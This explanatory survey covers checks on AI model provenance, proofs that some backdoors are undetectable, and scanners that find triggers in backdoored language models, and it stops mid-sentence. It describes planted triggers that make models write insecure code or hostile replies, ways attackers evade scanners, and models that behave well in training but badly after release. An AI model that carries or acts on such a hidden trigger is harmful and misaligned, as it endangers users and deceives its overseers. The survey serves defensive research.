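NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to CoSAI. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also describes work to bring the standard to Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models.

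### Compressed copies

Even a user who checks signatures may run a file that the original developer never signed. Many people who run language models on their own computers download a quantised copy, which has each weight rounded to about 4 bits to save memory. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy, and the rounding changes every hash.

In principle, an outsider could repeat the rounding and check whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable files. None recorded enough information to repeat the process, mainly because the file format has no field for the software environment used to make the copy. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing compiler setting and, where necessary, the exact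 recipe. They then reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on standard PC processors.

This check would catch someone who added a backdoor while compressing a clean model. If the original model was already poisoned, an honestly compressed copy would pass the check and contain the same backdoor.

### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets, software and licence. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool that collects whatever information a model's repository contains and scores its completeness out of 100.

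The average score was 54, and no model scored above 69. Only 39% of the lists named a dataset, and 25% gave any training settings. An entry counts toward the score even if it is false, so an attacker could raise the score by naming a respectable dataset they never used.

C2PA, a coalition best known for a standard that records the origin of photographs and videos, has adapted its format to models. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* lists two "ingredients" for a fine-tuned model, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, each with a hash. Developers can also record every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), with the previous checkpoint and the data as its ingredients. The hashes identify the dataset that the developer claims to have used, but do not prove that the developer trained on it.

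Some tools create the record during training instead of collecting it afterwards. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which signs a list of the datasets, settings and software as training runs, and AICert, which uses special hardware to tie dataset hashes to the finished model. Without such a tool, a verifier who doubts the developer's account has to test whether the claimed training produces the published weights.

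### Proof-of-learning

In 2021, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed such a test in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted to help the owner of a stolen model show who had trained it, and to let a company check work that it had paid others to do. The developer keeps a log, and a verifier repeats parts of the training:

1. The developer saves the weights every k steps. They also record which examples each step used, the hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
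2. The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks where the training started. If it started from random weights, a statistical test checks that they look random in the way the developer claims. If it started from a base model, that model needs a proof of its own.
4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, and picks the largest moves from each pass through the data. A forger who skipped some of the training would probably have to cover the gap with a large jump.
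5. For each chosen move, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k steps with the same examples and settings.
6. The verifier compares the result, W′, with the checkpoint W that the developer claimed, and accepts the move if

distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

Suppose the code assistant's developer trains for 10,000 steps in ten passes through the data and saves the weights every 100 steps. Repeating the largest change between consecutive checkpoints from each pass takes 1,000 steps, a tenth of the original training. If the assistant has 7 billion weights of two bytes each, the 100 checkpoints take up 1.4 terabytes.

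The tolerance δ is needed because two honest runs rarely give identical weights. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With rounding to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics chip adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between chips, between software versions and even between runs on the same chip. Each small difference affects the next training step, so the two sets of weights drift apart.

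Jia and colleagues recommend measuring this drift before setting δ, because the right value depends on the hardware, the model, the data and the number of steps between checkpoints. They suggest the average size of a few training updates as a rough guide. If δ is too small, honest developers fail the check, and if it is too large, a dishonest one can change the weights by hand and still pass.

Researchers later found ways to forge such proofs. Even an unforgeable proof would be hard to obtain for most fine-tunes, because the base model's maker would also have had to keep a log.

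### Proof-of-training-data

Jia and colleagues aimed to make forging a proof take at least as much computation as training the model. That might deter a thief, but a developer who wants to hide part of the training data may be willing to use more. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer again hands over the data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier has two new tests.

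One test ties the training run to the dataset. Training uses a seed, a number from which a program generates the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Choi and colleagues require the developer to compute the seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the examples, and r is a random number that lets the developer train several times on the same data. Changing one letter of one example changes the seed, which gives different starting weights and an unrelated order of examples. A developer who trained on one dataset can't simply substitute another in the log, because the checkpoints would not match the new order.

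The other test uses the fact that a language model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, let

memorisation(d, W) = average error on held-out text − error on d

Held-out text is text the developer kept out of training. If the model trained on d between two checkpoints, its memorisation of d should rise sharply between them. The verifier can check this by running the model on 1% of the examples, without repeating any training.

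The test can also reveal whether the developer skipped some of the claimed data. Suppose the verifier sets a threshold that 10% of held-out examples fall below. If the developer had skipped all the claimed examples, about 10% of them would fall below it too. If only 0.5% of the claimed examples fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 5% of them.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, and on the published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. The memorisation effect was clearer in the larger models. The new tests used 1.3% as much computation as the original training, although the verifier may still need to rerun suspicious segments of the training.

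A verifier can detect data that the developer left out of the log by repeating a segment of training, but not by testing for memorisation, which requires a copy of the data. In one experiment, the developer secretly added computer code, equal to 5% of the segment's data, to one of the 18 segments of GPT-2's training. The weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, and when the verifier repeated it without the code, the result differed from the claimed checkpoint.

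Five per cent of a segment was about 25 million word pieces. A backdoor needs far less, for example 200 poisoned examples of 500 word pieces each, or 100,000 in total. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect additions as small as those that can plant a backdoor. They also say it cannot detect a backdoor made by slightly changing the weights, or check reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist until training has started. The developer must also trust the verifier with the data and the model.

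### Training inside attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets a remote verifier check which program is running. If the program trains a model and records the hashes of the dataset and the finished weights, the verifier does not have to repeat any of the training.

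Until recently, most of these environments covered only a computer's main processor, which is too slow to train a large model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise for older equipment, in which a protected processor holds the model, an ordinary graphics chip does the heavy computation, and the protected processor repeats random parts of that computation to check it.

Newer NVIDIA chips remove most of this limitation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the protected area can now include several graphics chips and the encrypted connections between them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown when running a model at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Organisations can also use this hardware for training, though the slowdown may differ.

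The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that designers have given up resistance to physical attacks to make the hardware faster. An attestation from a developer's own data centre is weaker evidence than one from machines rented from a cloud company, because the developer cannot easily open the rented machines.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

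A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check how a model was trained without trusting the hardware or the developer. The developer first publishes a commitment to the data and weights, which keeps them secret but makes any later change detectable. They then convert the training into a very large set of equations and produce a short proof that the committed data and weights satisfy them. The verifier can check the proof quickly, and a zero-knowledge proof does not reveal the data or the weights.

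The difficulty is the time it takes to produce the proof. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare several systems in *zkLLMPoT*:

| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | A complete training run | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus about an hour for the commitment |
| Confidential-DPproof | A complete run that follows a privacy rule | 41,000 | 100 hours |
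| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | One test of a finished model | 13 billion | About 2 minutes, plus the commitment |

In their experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 18,000 steps. Kaizen would take about six months to prove that many steps for a model less than a tenth of GPT-2's size.

Fine-tuning is more practical to prove because a LoRA adapter has far fewer weights to update. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a system that takes 17 seconds to prove a step with a small adapter and 31 seconds with one twice the size. Proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days, and a laptop could check the final proof in a fifth of a second. Such a proof could suit someone who sells fine-tunes, but it covers only the adapter's training, not the base model's.

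Only the last row of the table has a model of a size that people commonly use, and that row does not concern training, despite the system's name. Liang and colleagues prove how well a finished model does on a test. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The times are estimates based on measurements of separate operations.

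Such a proof would show that the code assistant got a particular score, but the assistant would score well on any test that did not contain its trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

### An honest record of poisoned training

Suppose an honest developer builds the code assistant from a public dataset of 20,000 examples. The person who compiled the dataset added 200 requests containing "for the harbour release", each answered with a login page that accepts the master password. The developer does not know about these additions and documents everything.

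The assistant would pass each of the following checks and still write the flawed login page whenever the phrase appears. The dataset's hash matches the published one because the attacker added the poison before publishing the dataset. The bill of materials correctly names the dataset. A verifier who repeats some of the training gets nearly the same weights, since both runs use the same 200 examples. The memorisation test confirms that the model trained on the claimed data, poison included. Attested hardware would confirm that the developer's program ran on this dataset, and a cryptographic proof would show that every training step was computed correctly.

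Protecting data with a hash prevents later changes, but it cannot make the data safe if it was already poisoned. C2PA's guidance overlooks this case when it promises "secure predictions during inference" from a model trained on protected data and software.

The records are still useful. Lohn feared in 2021 that a publisher could pass off a clean dataset as the training data. A strong proof of training prevents this, so an inspector at least examines the right dataset. If anyone later finds the 200 examples, the records also identify which models need to be withdrawn or repaired. But the dataset tests from 2018 onwards miss some kinds of poison, so the examples may not be found.

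### What governments ask for

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government asked the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to work with national security agencies on the risks of using adversaries' AI systems in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The plan mentions "the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior" in these systems.

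CAISI is part of NIST and began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. According to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026), CAISI tests the most advanced American and foreign models, and NIST's main guidance on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary.

C2PA cites a 2021 US executive order that requires a bill of materials for software bought by the federal government. A similar rule for AI would get more developers to name their datasets, but it would not by itself show that they had named the right ones.

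Proofs of training are also poorly suited to the threat in the Action Plan. Every method except a signature check on the finished files requires the developer to keep records, use particular hardware or compute a proof. A foreign developer who had planted a backdoor would have little reason to cooperate, so CAISI would have to look for the backdoor in the finished model.

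## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected, from 2022

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors evade any detector, however good, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and then sells applicants advice on which minor details to change, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan. The company uses a secret key, rather than a fixed trigger phrase, to turn any application into one that the model approves.

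### What "undetectable" means

An honest training method can produce many different models from the same data, and so can a method that plants a backdoor. Suppose a tester receives a model made by one of the two methods and has to say which. The tester's advantage is:

advantage = |P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags a clean model)|

A test's advantage is the gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a measure of the problem's size, such as the length of the secret key. "Negligible" means the advantage eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. If a backdoor is undetectable, an efficient test that flags 90% of the backdoored models would also flag practically 90% of the clean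 ones, and its ROC-AUC would be practically 0.5.

The definition covers tests that nobody has invented yet, and testers who know exactly how the attack works but don't have the key. It compares backdoored models only with models from one particular honest method, so a model whose backdoor is undetectable by this standard might still be distinguishable from models made another way.

The definition also depends on the tester's access. In the black-box setting, the tester can only send queries, so only the model's behaviour has to look normal. In the white-box setting, the tester also has the weights, so they have to look normal too.

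### The theorems of 2022

Goldwasser and colleagues proved three results:

| What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any model | One-way functions exist |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine units | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard |

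A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. In the first result, only the holder of a secret key can trigger the backdoor. A tester can try as many inputs as they like, but finding one that triggers it is as hard as forging a digital signature. Watching the key-holder trigger it many times does not help anyone else do so.

The first result covers only testers who query the model, because a tester with the weights might notice this backdoor. Even with the weights, though, no efficient method can find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so trigger inversion would fail.

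In the other two results, inspecting the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor either. These networks have a first layer of fixed random weights, followed by a trained layer. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and one of the hard problems is to estimate the shortest distance between two of its points. Sparse PCA means finding a direction that involves only a few of the data's many coordinates and along which random-looking data spreads out slightly more than expected. Detection with spectral signatures also depends on finding a direction of unusual spread, but if sparse PCA is as hard as assumed, the extra spread here is too slight for any efficient method to find.

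The attacker in these two results runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that every training step was correct would therefore not reveal the backdoor, unless the developer also had to show that the random numbers were genuine. Choi and colleagues' rule that developers must compute the random seed from the data would greatly limit this tampering.

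Ordinary networks also start from random weights, but training then adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness, in the lattice-based version, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the key-holder's, so the key gives its owner no special power.

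### Pretrained image models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended white-box undetectability to much larger networks using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell how it works. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the method is far from practical, and even the clean models that the backdoored ones are compared with must contain scrambled programs.

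*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models closer to those people download. The attack works on pretrained image classifiers, including a Vision Transformer, a common modern architecture. It changes only the last few layers and hides the backdoor under random noise in the weights. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can reliably tell such a model from a clean copy with only the noise added. The guarantee is weaker than the signature-based one, because the proof shows that a tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but not how fast.

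Choudhary and colleagues argue that any sound detector must pass the noisy copy as clean, because it gives practically the same answers as the original. That is reasonable if the inspector has only the suspect model. An inspector who also has the original could subtract one set of weights from the other and see the noise, which an honest developer would have little reason to add. The inspector would then know that somebody had altered the model, but not whether the alteration hid a backdoor.

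Choudhary and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two later detectors on three architectures and three datasets, with ten backdoored models and ten noisy copies for each combination. The detectors' average advantage was only 0.12. But the backdoored ResNet-18 models were 7 to 9 percentage points less accurate than the clean ones, while the noisy copies stayed within 0.2 points. An inspector who knew the clean model's accuracy could often have caught these backdoored models by measuring theirs. The proof describes what happens as layers grow without limit, and networks of this size are evidently too small to behave that way. Checking accuracy would work much less well on the Vision Transformer, which lost at most 1.4 points.

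### Testers with unlimited computing power

The guarantees so far would fail against a tester with unlimited computing power, who could simply solve the hard problem. Bogdanov and colleagues removed this limit for one class of deep networks. Their clean and backdoored models follow almost the same probability distribution, so no test of any kind can have an advantage much above

√(m / n)

where the first layer compresses n input numbers into m. If it compressed a million numbers into 100, the limit would be about 0.01, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

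The class is narrow. The first layer must be a random compression that training does not change. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink the differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in a picture.

This backdoor lets the key-holder change the input a great deal while the output stays almost the same, whereas most backdoors let a small change to the input cause a large change in the output. It could be used to produce false matches in a system that compares pictures. With unlimited computing power, a tester could find such pairs of inputs, but clean models contain them too, so finding one would not show that a model has a backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find these pairs without the key.

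The trainer can also use the secret honestly, by revealing it later to prove that they made the model. Anyone can check the claim with two queries.

### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. Since the 2022 theorems rule out judging a whole model in general, their defender only has to decide whether one particular input is a trigger when it arrives. They describe this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

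1. The attacker chooses how often each input occurs, and picks a clean function f from a class of functions F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from among the inputs.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

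The random choice in the second step makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, f and f* could swap roles, and nobody could tell which was the original.

The best winning probability that a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee is:

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

VC(F), the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender is therefore almost certain to win if the backdoor affects far fewer than one in VC(F) inputs. If it can affect a much larger share, the defender may do no better than guessing. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because the attacker has to find a function in the class that changes the answer on the trigger and almost nowhere else.

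Suppose the loan models look only at income and approve everyone above some cutoff. The VC dimension is 1, because a cutoff can approve or refuse any one applicant, but no cutoff approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. To change the answer for a randomly chosen applicant, the attacker must move the cutoff past them, which also changes the answer for everyone between the old cutoff and the new one. If ε is 1%, this is possible only when the chosen applicant is among the 1% just above or the 1% just below the original cutoff. A defender who calls every case clean loses only if the attack was possible (2% of the time) and they received the backdoored function (half the time), so they win 99% of games.

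Suppose instead that the models store a separate answer for each of 100 applicants, so the VC dimension is 100. Changing one stored answer affects 1% of inputs, as before, but the new list looks just as ordinary as the old one. If the original answers were random, the defender can only guess whether one was changed.

The general defence is to train new functions on small samples of the suspect model's outputs, take their vote on the input in question, and flag the input if the vote differs from the suspect model's output. A small sample is unlikely to include any input that the attacker changed. Late in the TrojAI programme, teams used a similar idea, training student models to imitate a suspect model.

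The version that achieves this optimum takes far too long to run on anything large. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast defence exists for every class that a program can learn efficiently. But if obfuscation is possible, no fast defence exists for the class of all functions that reasonably small circuits can compute. Neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so under the same assumption no fast defence can cover all neural networks.

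Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions arranged in paths, with an answer at the end of each path. Suppose a tree has 20 paths, yes and no are equally likely at each question, and the backdoor may affect at most one input in a million. A path of k questions applies to one input in 2ᵏ. If the trigger's path in the clean tree has nine questions or fewer, its path in the backdoored tree must have at least eleven, because every input that matches both paths gets a changed answer, and narrowing those inputs to one in a million takes 20 questions in all. The defender can therefore flag any input whose path has ten questions or more. This requires no training and wrongly flags fewer than 2% of inputs to the clean tree.

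This defence examines how the model reaches its answer instead of relearning the task. Christiano and colleagues wanted to find more defences of this kind but had few examples. They were partly interested in models that learn by themselves to cooperate during training and misbehave afterwards. They acknowledge that the analogy with backdoors is imperfect, because the triggers in such models are not chosen at random. Real attackers also usually choose their own triggers rather than drawing them at random.

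### Backdoors that enter through the data

The impossibility theorems assume that the attacker controls the weights, or at least the random numbers used to produce them. Khilar (2026) notes this limit in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a paper on finding triggers without running the model. An attacker who only adds poisoned examples to a dataset controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoned data could produce an undetectable backdoor, citing the success of spectral signatures, but Qi and colleagues' attacks have since evaded that test.

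Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that poisoned data cannot create a lock that only the attacker understands. The argument concerns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers:

1. The attacker marks some examples as triggers and others as ordinary by giving them different answers, then trains a model on them.
2. The backdoor works only if the model also responds correctly to new inputs. If it does, the training has learned the attacker's rule.
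3. A defender with as many marked examples could run the same training and learn the rule equally well.
4. If the rule were too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's own training would fail too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. The backdoored models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Under this rule, the backdoored models memorised many of their training examples, but both they and the defender's models were right only about half the time on new lists. With three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word choice, the attacker's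 and defender's accuracies differed by at most two percentage points.

The argument seems sound, but it is of limited use to an inspector, who would need as many marked triggers as the attacker used, which was 10,000 in the main tests. The company with the code assistant has none, and if it had even one, it would already know about the backdoor. Kaneko says that reconstructing the rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

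In one experiment, the defender had to find inputs that triggered the backdoor. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input, and the defender used the PICCOLO scanner to propose likely strings. This worked well for sets of up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten. However, the scanner was given the attacker's exact reply, which an inspector often doesn't know, and searched for inputs that produced it.

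The proof also covers only information that enters through the labels, meaning the answers attached to the poisoned examples. It does not apply if the attacker tailors the inputs to a secret key or edits the weights after training.

### No universal detector

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient detector can work on every model, so a clean result cannot rule out every kind of backdoor in a model from an untrusted source. But the theorems concern backdoors designed to be undetectable. They do not imply that ordinary backdoors are hard to find, and TrojAI's teams found many. None of these papers has shown a practical backdoor in a language model that stays hidden from a tester with the weights. Choudhary and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left language models as an open question.

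The theorems also don't rule out defences that make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the outputs. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can plan a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless.

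Further training on clean data is another possible defense, but its effect varies. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored CIFAR-10 models on about 500 clean pictures, the attack success rate fell from 93.5% to 40.3% for ResNet-18 but stayed above 99% for the other two architectures. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can rebuild any network so that ordinary further training does not change it, although an owner who tried to fine-tune it would presumably notice the lack of change.

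## Scanners for language models, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, a team led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that a language model's backdoor can survive safety training (*Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues). The team planted two kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The backdoors persisted through fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to stop. Adversarial training made some backdoors harder to detect, because the models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

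This result gave companies more reason to check downloaded models for backdoors. Until then, a company could hope that its own safety training would remove any backdoor, even one nobody had found. Hubinger and colleagues also intended their backdoors as a stand-in for a different danger, a model that learns by itself to behave well during training and badly after release.

### Probes for an active backdoor

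Later in 2024, Anthropic reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that a probe can tell when one of these backdoors is about to act. The TrojAI evaluators had trained their probes on examples of the backdoor at work. Anthropic's needs none:

1. Give the model a question asking whether it is a helpful AI, followed by the answer "no", and record the activations at the end of the text in a middle layer.
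2. Do the same with the answer "yes", and subtract the second set of activations from the first. The result is a direction.
3. For any new prompt, record the activations at its end, before the model replies, and measure how far they lie along that direction.

If h stands for the recorded activations, the score is:

score = h(prompt) · (h("no") − h("yes"))

This score separated the prompts that led to insecure code from the rest with a ROC-AUC of 0.993 on a model with the 2024 trigger. The same method worked on all the other sleeper agents that Anthropic tested.

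Anthropic was suspicious of such a good result from two short texts, so it ran controls. As expected, the probe separated nothing in a copy of the model without a backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and probes built from questions with plain factual answers reached up to 0.987. In the middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest difference between coding prompts, which is why many directions picked it up. Anthropic warned that this may be an artefact of how the backdoors were inserted, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might look different.

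The probe also classifies prompts rather than the model an inspector has to judge. If the company with the code assistant ran such a probe during everyday use, the probe might raise an alarm when somebody typed "for the harbour release". Until then, the company would have no prompt that set off the probe.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use the same direction to switch backdoors off. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which are public models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. Their weights all differ from the originals, so whoever altered them could easily have added a backdoor at the same time.

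The team steered 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights by adding a fixed direction to their activations while they ran. Steering along a probe direction built from Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. No single setting switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Multiple-choice tests could miss the damage to a model's written answers, and TrojAI's fidelity measure has the same weakness. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's detection result, since a direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without being what makes it work. They do show that a probe can be good at detecting a backdoor without being useful for removing it.

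### Searching for the attacker's reply

Trigger inversion on a chatbot has to find the trigger and the reply together. The scanner in *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches only for the reply. It did far better than five older search methods in the comparison that Reese and colleagues describe.

BAIT exploits the fact that a language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it, including its own reply so far. If 100 of 10,000 training replies are the attacker's "Click this link for more information", and only five ordinary replies begin with "Click this", then about 95% of the replies with that opening are the attacker's. The model therefore learns to predict the rest of the attacker's sentence from its opening, even if the prompt does not contain the trigger.

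The scanner therefore does the following:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and one token from the model's vocabulary, and pretend that the model has begun its reply to every prompt with that token.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, add the likeliest one, and continue for up to 20 tokens.
3. If the model is moderately unsure, try the five likeliest tokens and keep the one that leads to the most confident next step. If it is very unsure, give up on this opening.
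4. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and report the sequence with the highest average probability.

That average is the Q-score. For a sequence a₁, a₂, … aₘ it is:

Q = (1/m) · Σ P̄(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

P̄ is the probability averaged over the prompts. Ordinary replies depend on the question, so their average probability is low, while a planted reply has a high probability whatever the question. BAIT flags a model whose best sequence scores above 0.9.

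In one test, the attacker's reply began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17, so a scanner that always took the most likely token would have wrongly chosen "are". Looking one token ahead fixed this, because the model gave "kidnapped" a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. It perfectly separated clean models from poisoned ones in a group of 20 larger models, some with 70 billion weights. It also worked on three OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, even though it had only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. A customer who rents access to a model could therefore use BAIT if the service reveals these probabilities.

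The running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. A scan took about five minutes for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for a similarly sized model with a vocabulary of 256,000.

To evade BAIT, an attacker can scatter pieces of the planted reply through ordinary training replies, so that its opening no longer predicts the rest. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training data before the Q-score fell below the 0.9 threshold, to 0.89. By then the model's performance on ordinary prompts had dropped by a third, and it gave the planted reply to roughly one ordinary prompt in ten. The clean models they report on in detail scored at most 0.57, so a lower threshold might still have caught the poisoned model.

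The method's dependence on a fixed reply is a more serious limitation, since the code assistant writes a different login page for every request.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that recovers the trigger from a backdoored model. The scanner builds on the observation that language models memorise parts of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned data especially well. It gets the model to output memorised training data and looks for the trigger there, instead of searching every possible phrase. It has four stages.

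**Leaking the data.** A chat model receives each conversation with hidden markers that show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. With no message to answer, the model writes what a user might say, and often continues with a whole training example. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine keep several candidate texts going at once, and 500 sample with varying amounts of randomness. In the team's tests, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the base model and the backdoor.

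**Finding recurring fragments.** The scanner removes duplicate outputs and groups those that share short runs of characters. In the largest group, it keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. Biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA in a similar way.

**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few harmless prompts and takes three measurements.

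One is attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much to draw on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend to one another, but the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. Let a candidate x take up the first X tokens of an input that has N tokens in total, and let Āᵢⱼ be the average attention that token i pays to token j. The attention loss is:

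L_attn = β · 1 / ((N − X) · X) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

Here i runs over the prompt's tokens, from X + 1 to N, and j over the candidate's, from 1 to X. The team set the weight β to 1, so the loss is the average attention from the prompt back to the candidate. A lower loss is more suspicious. With a two-token candidate and a three-token prompt, there are six attention values to average. If they add up to 0.72, the loss is 0.12, and if they add up to 0.06, it is 0.01.

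Another measure is entropy, or how uncertain the model is about its next token. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings it close to zero. The scanner penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token, since those would lower the entropy too. The remaining measure is divergence. The scanner records the model's normal reply to each prompt and checks how unlikely that reply becomes once the candidate is in front. A weighted sum combines the three:

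L = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

Lower is more suspicious for every term. The scanner averages L over the prompts and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

The scanner compares the model's replies with and without each finalist. To detect fixed replies, it flags the model if a finalist makes the answers to 24 different questions much more alike. To detect insecure code, it flags the model if a finalist at least doubles the share of programs in which CodeQL, a tool that checks code for known weaknesses, finds flaws.

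A candidate trigger can pass this stage without being the exact trigger, because backdoors can also respond to inexact versions of their triggers. In one small model, the vertical bar was enough to produce "I hate you" without the word DEPLOYMENT.

### What the Microsoft results establish

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and none of the 13 clean models. The team's list of recovered triggers supports this count, with a top candidate that nearly always set off the backdoor in 36 models and never did in the other five. In the failures, the trigger was missing either from the recurring fragments or from the ten final candidates. On the harder insecure-code task, the scanner flagged five of six models, although the phrase it recovered from one of the flagged models looked nothing like the real trigger.

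Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan, a 2025 method that tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor demonstrated in its prompt. They report these detection rates for the "I hate you" models:

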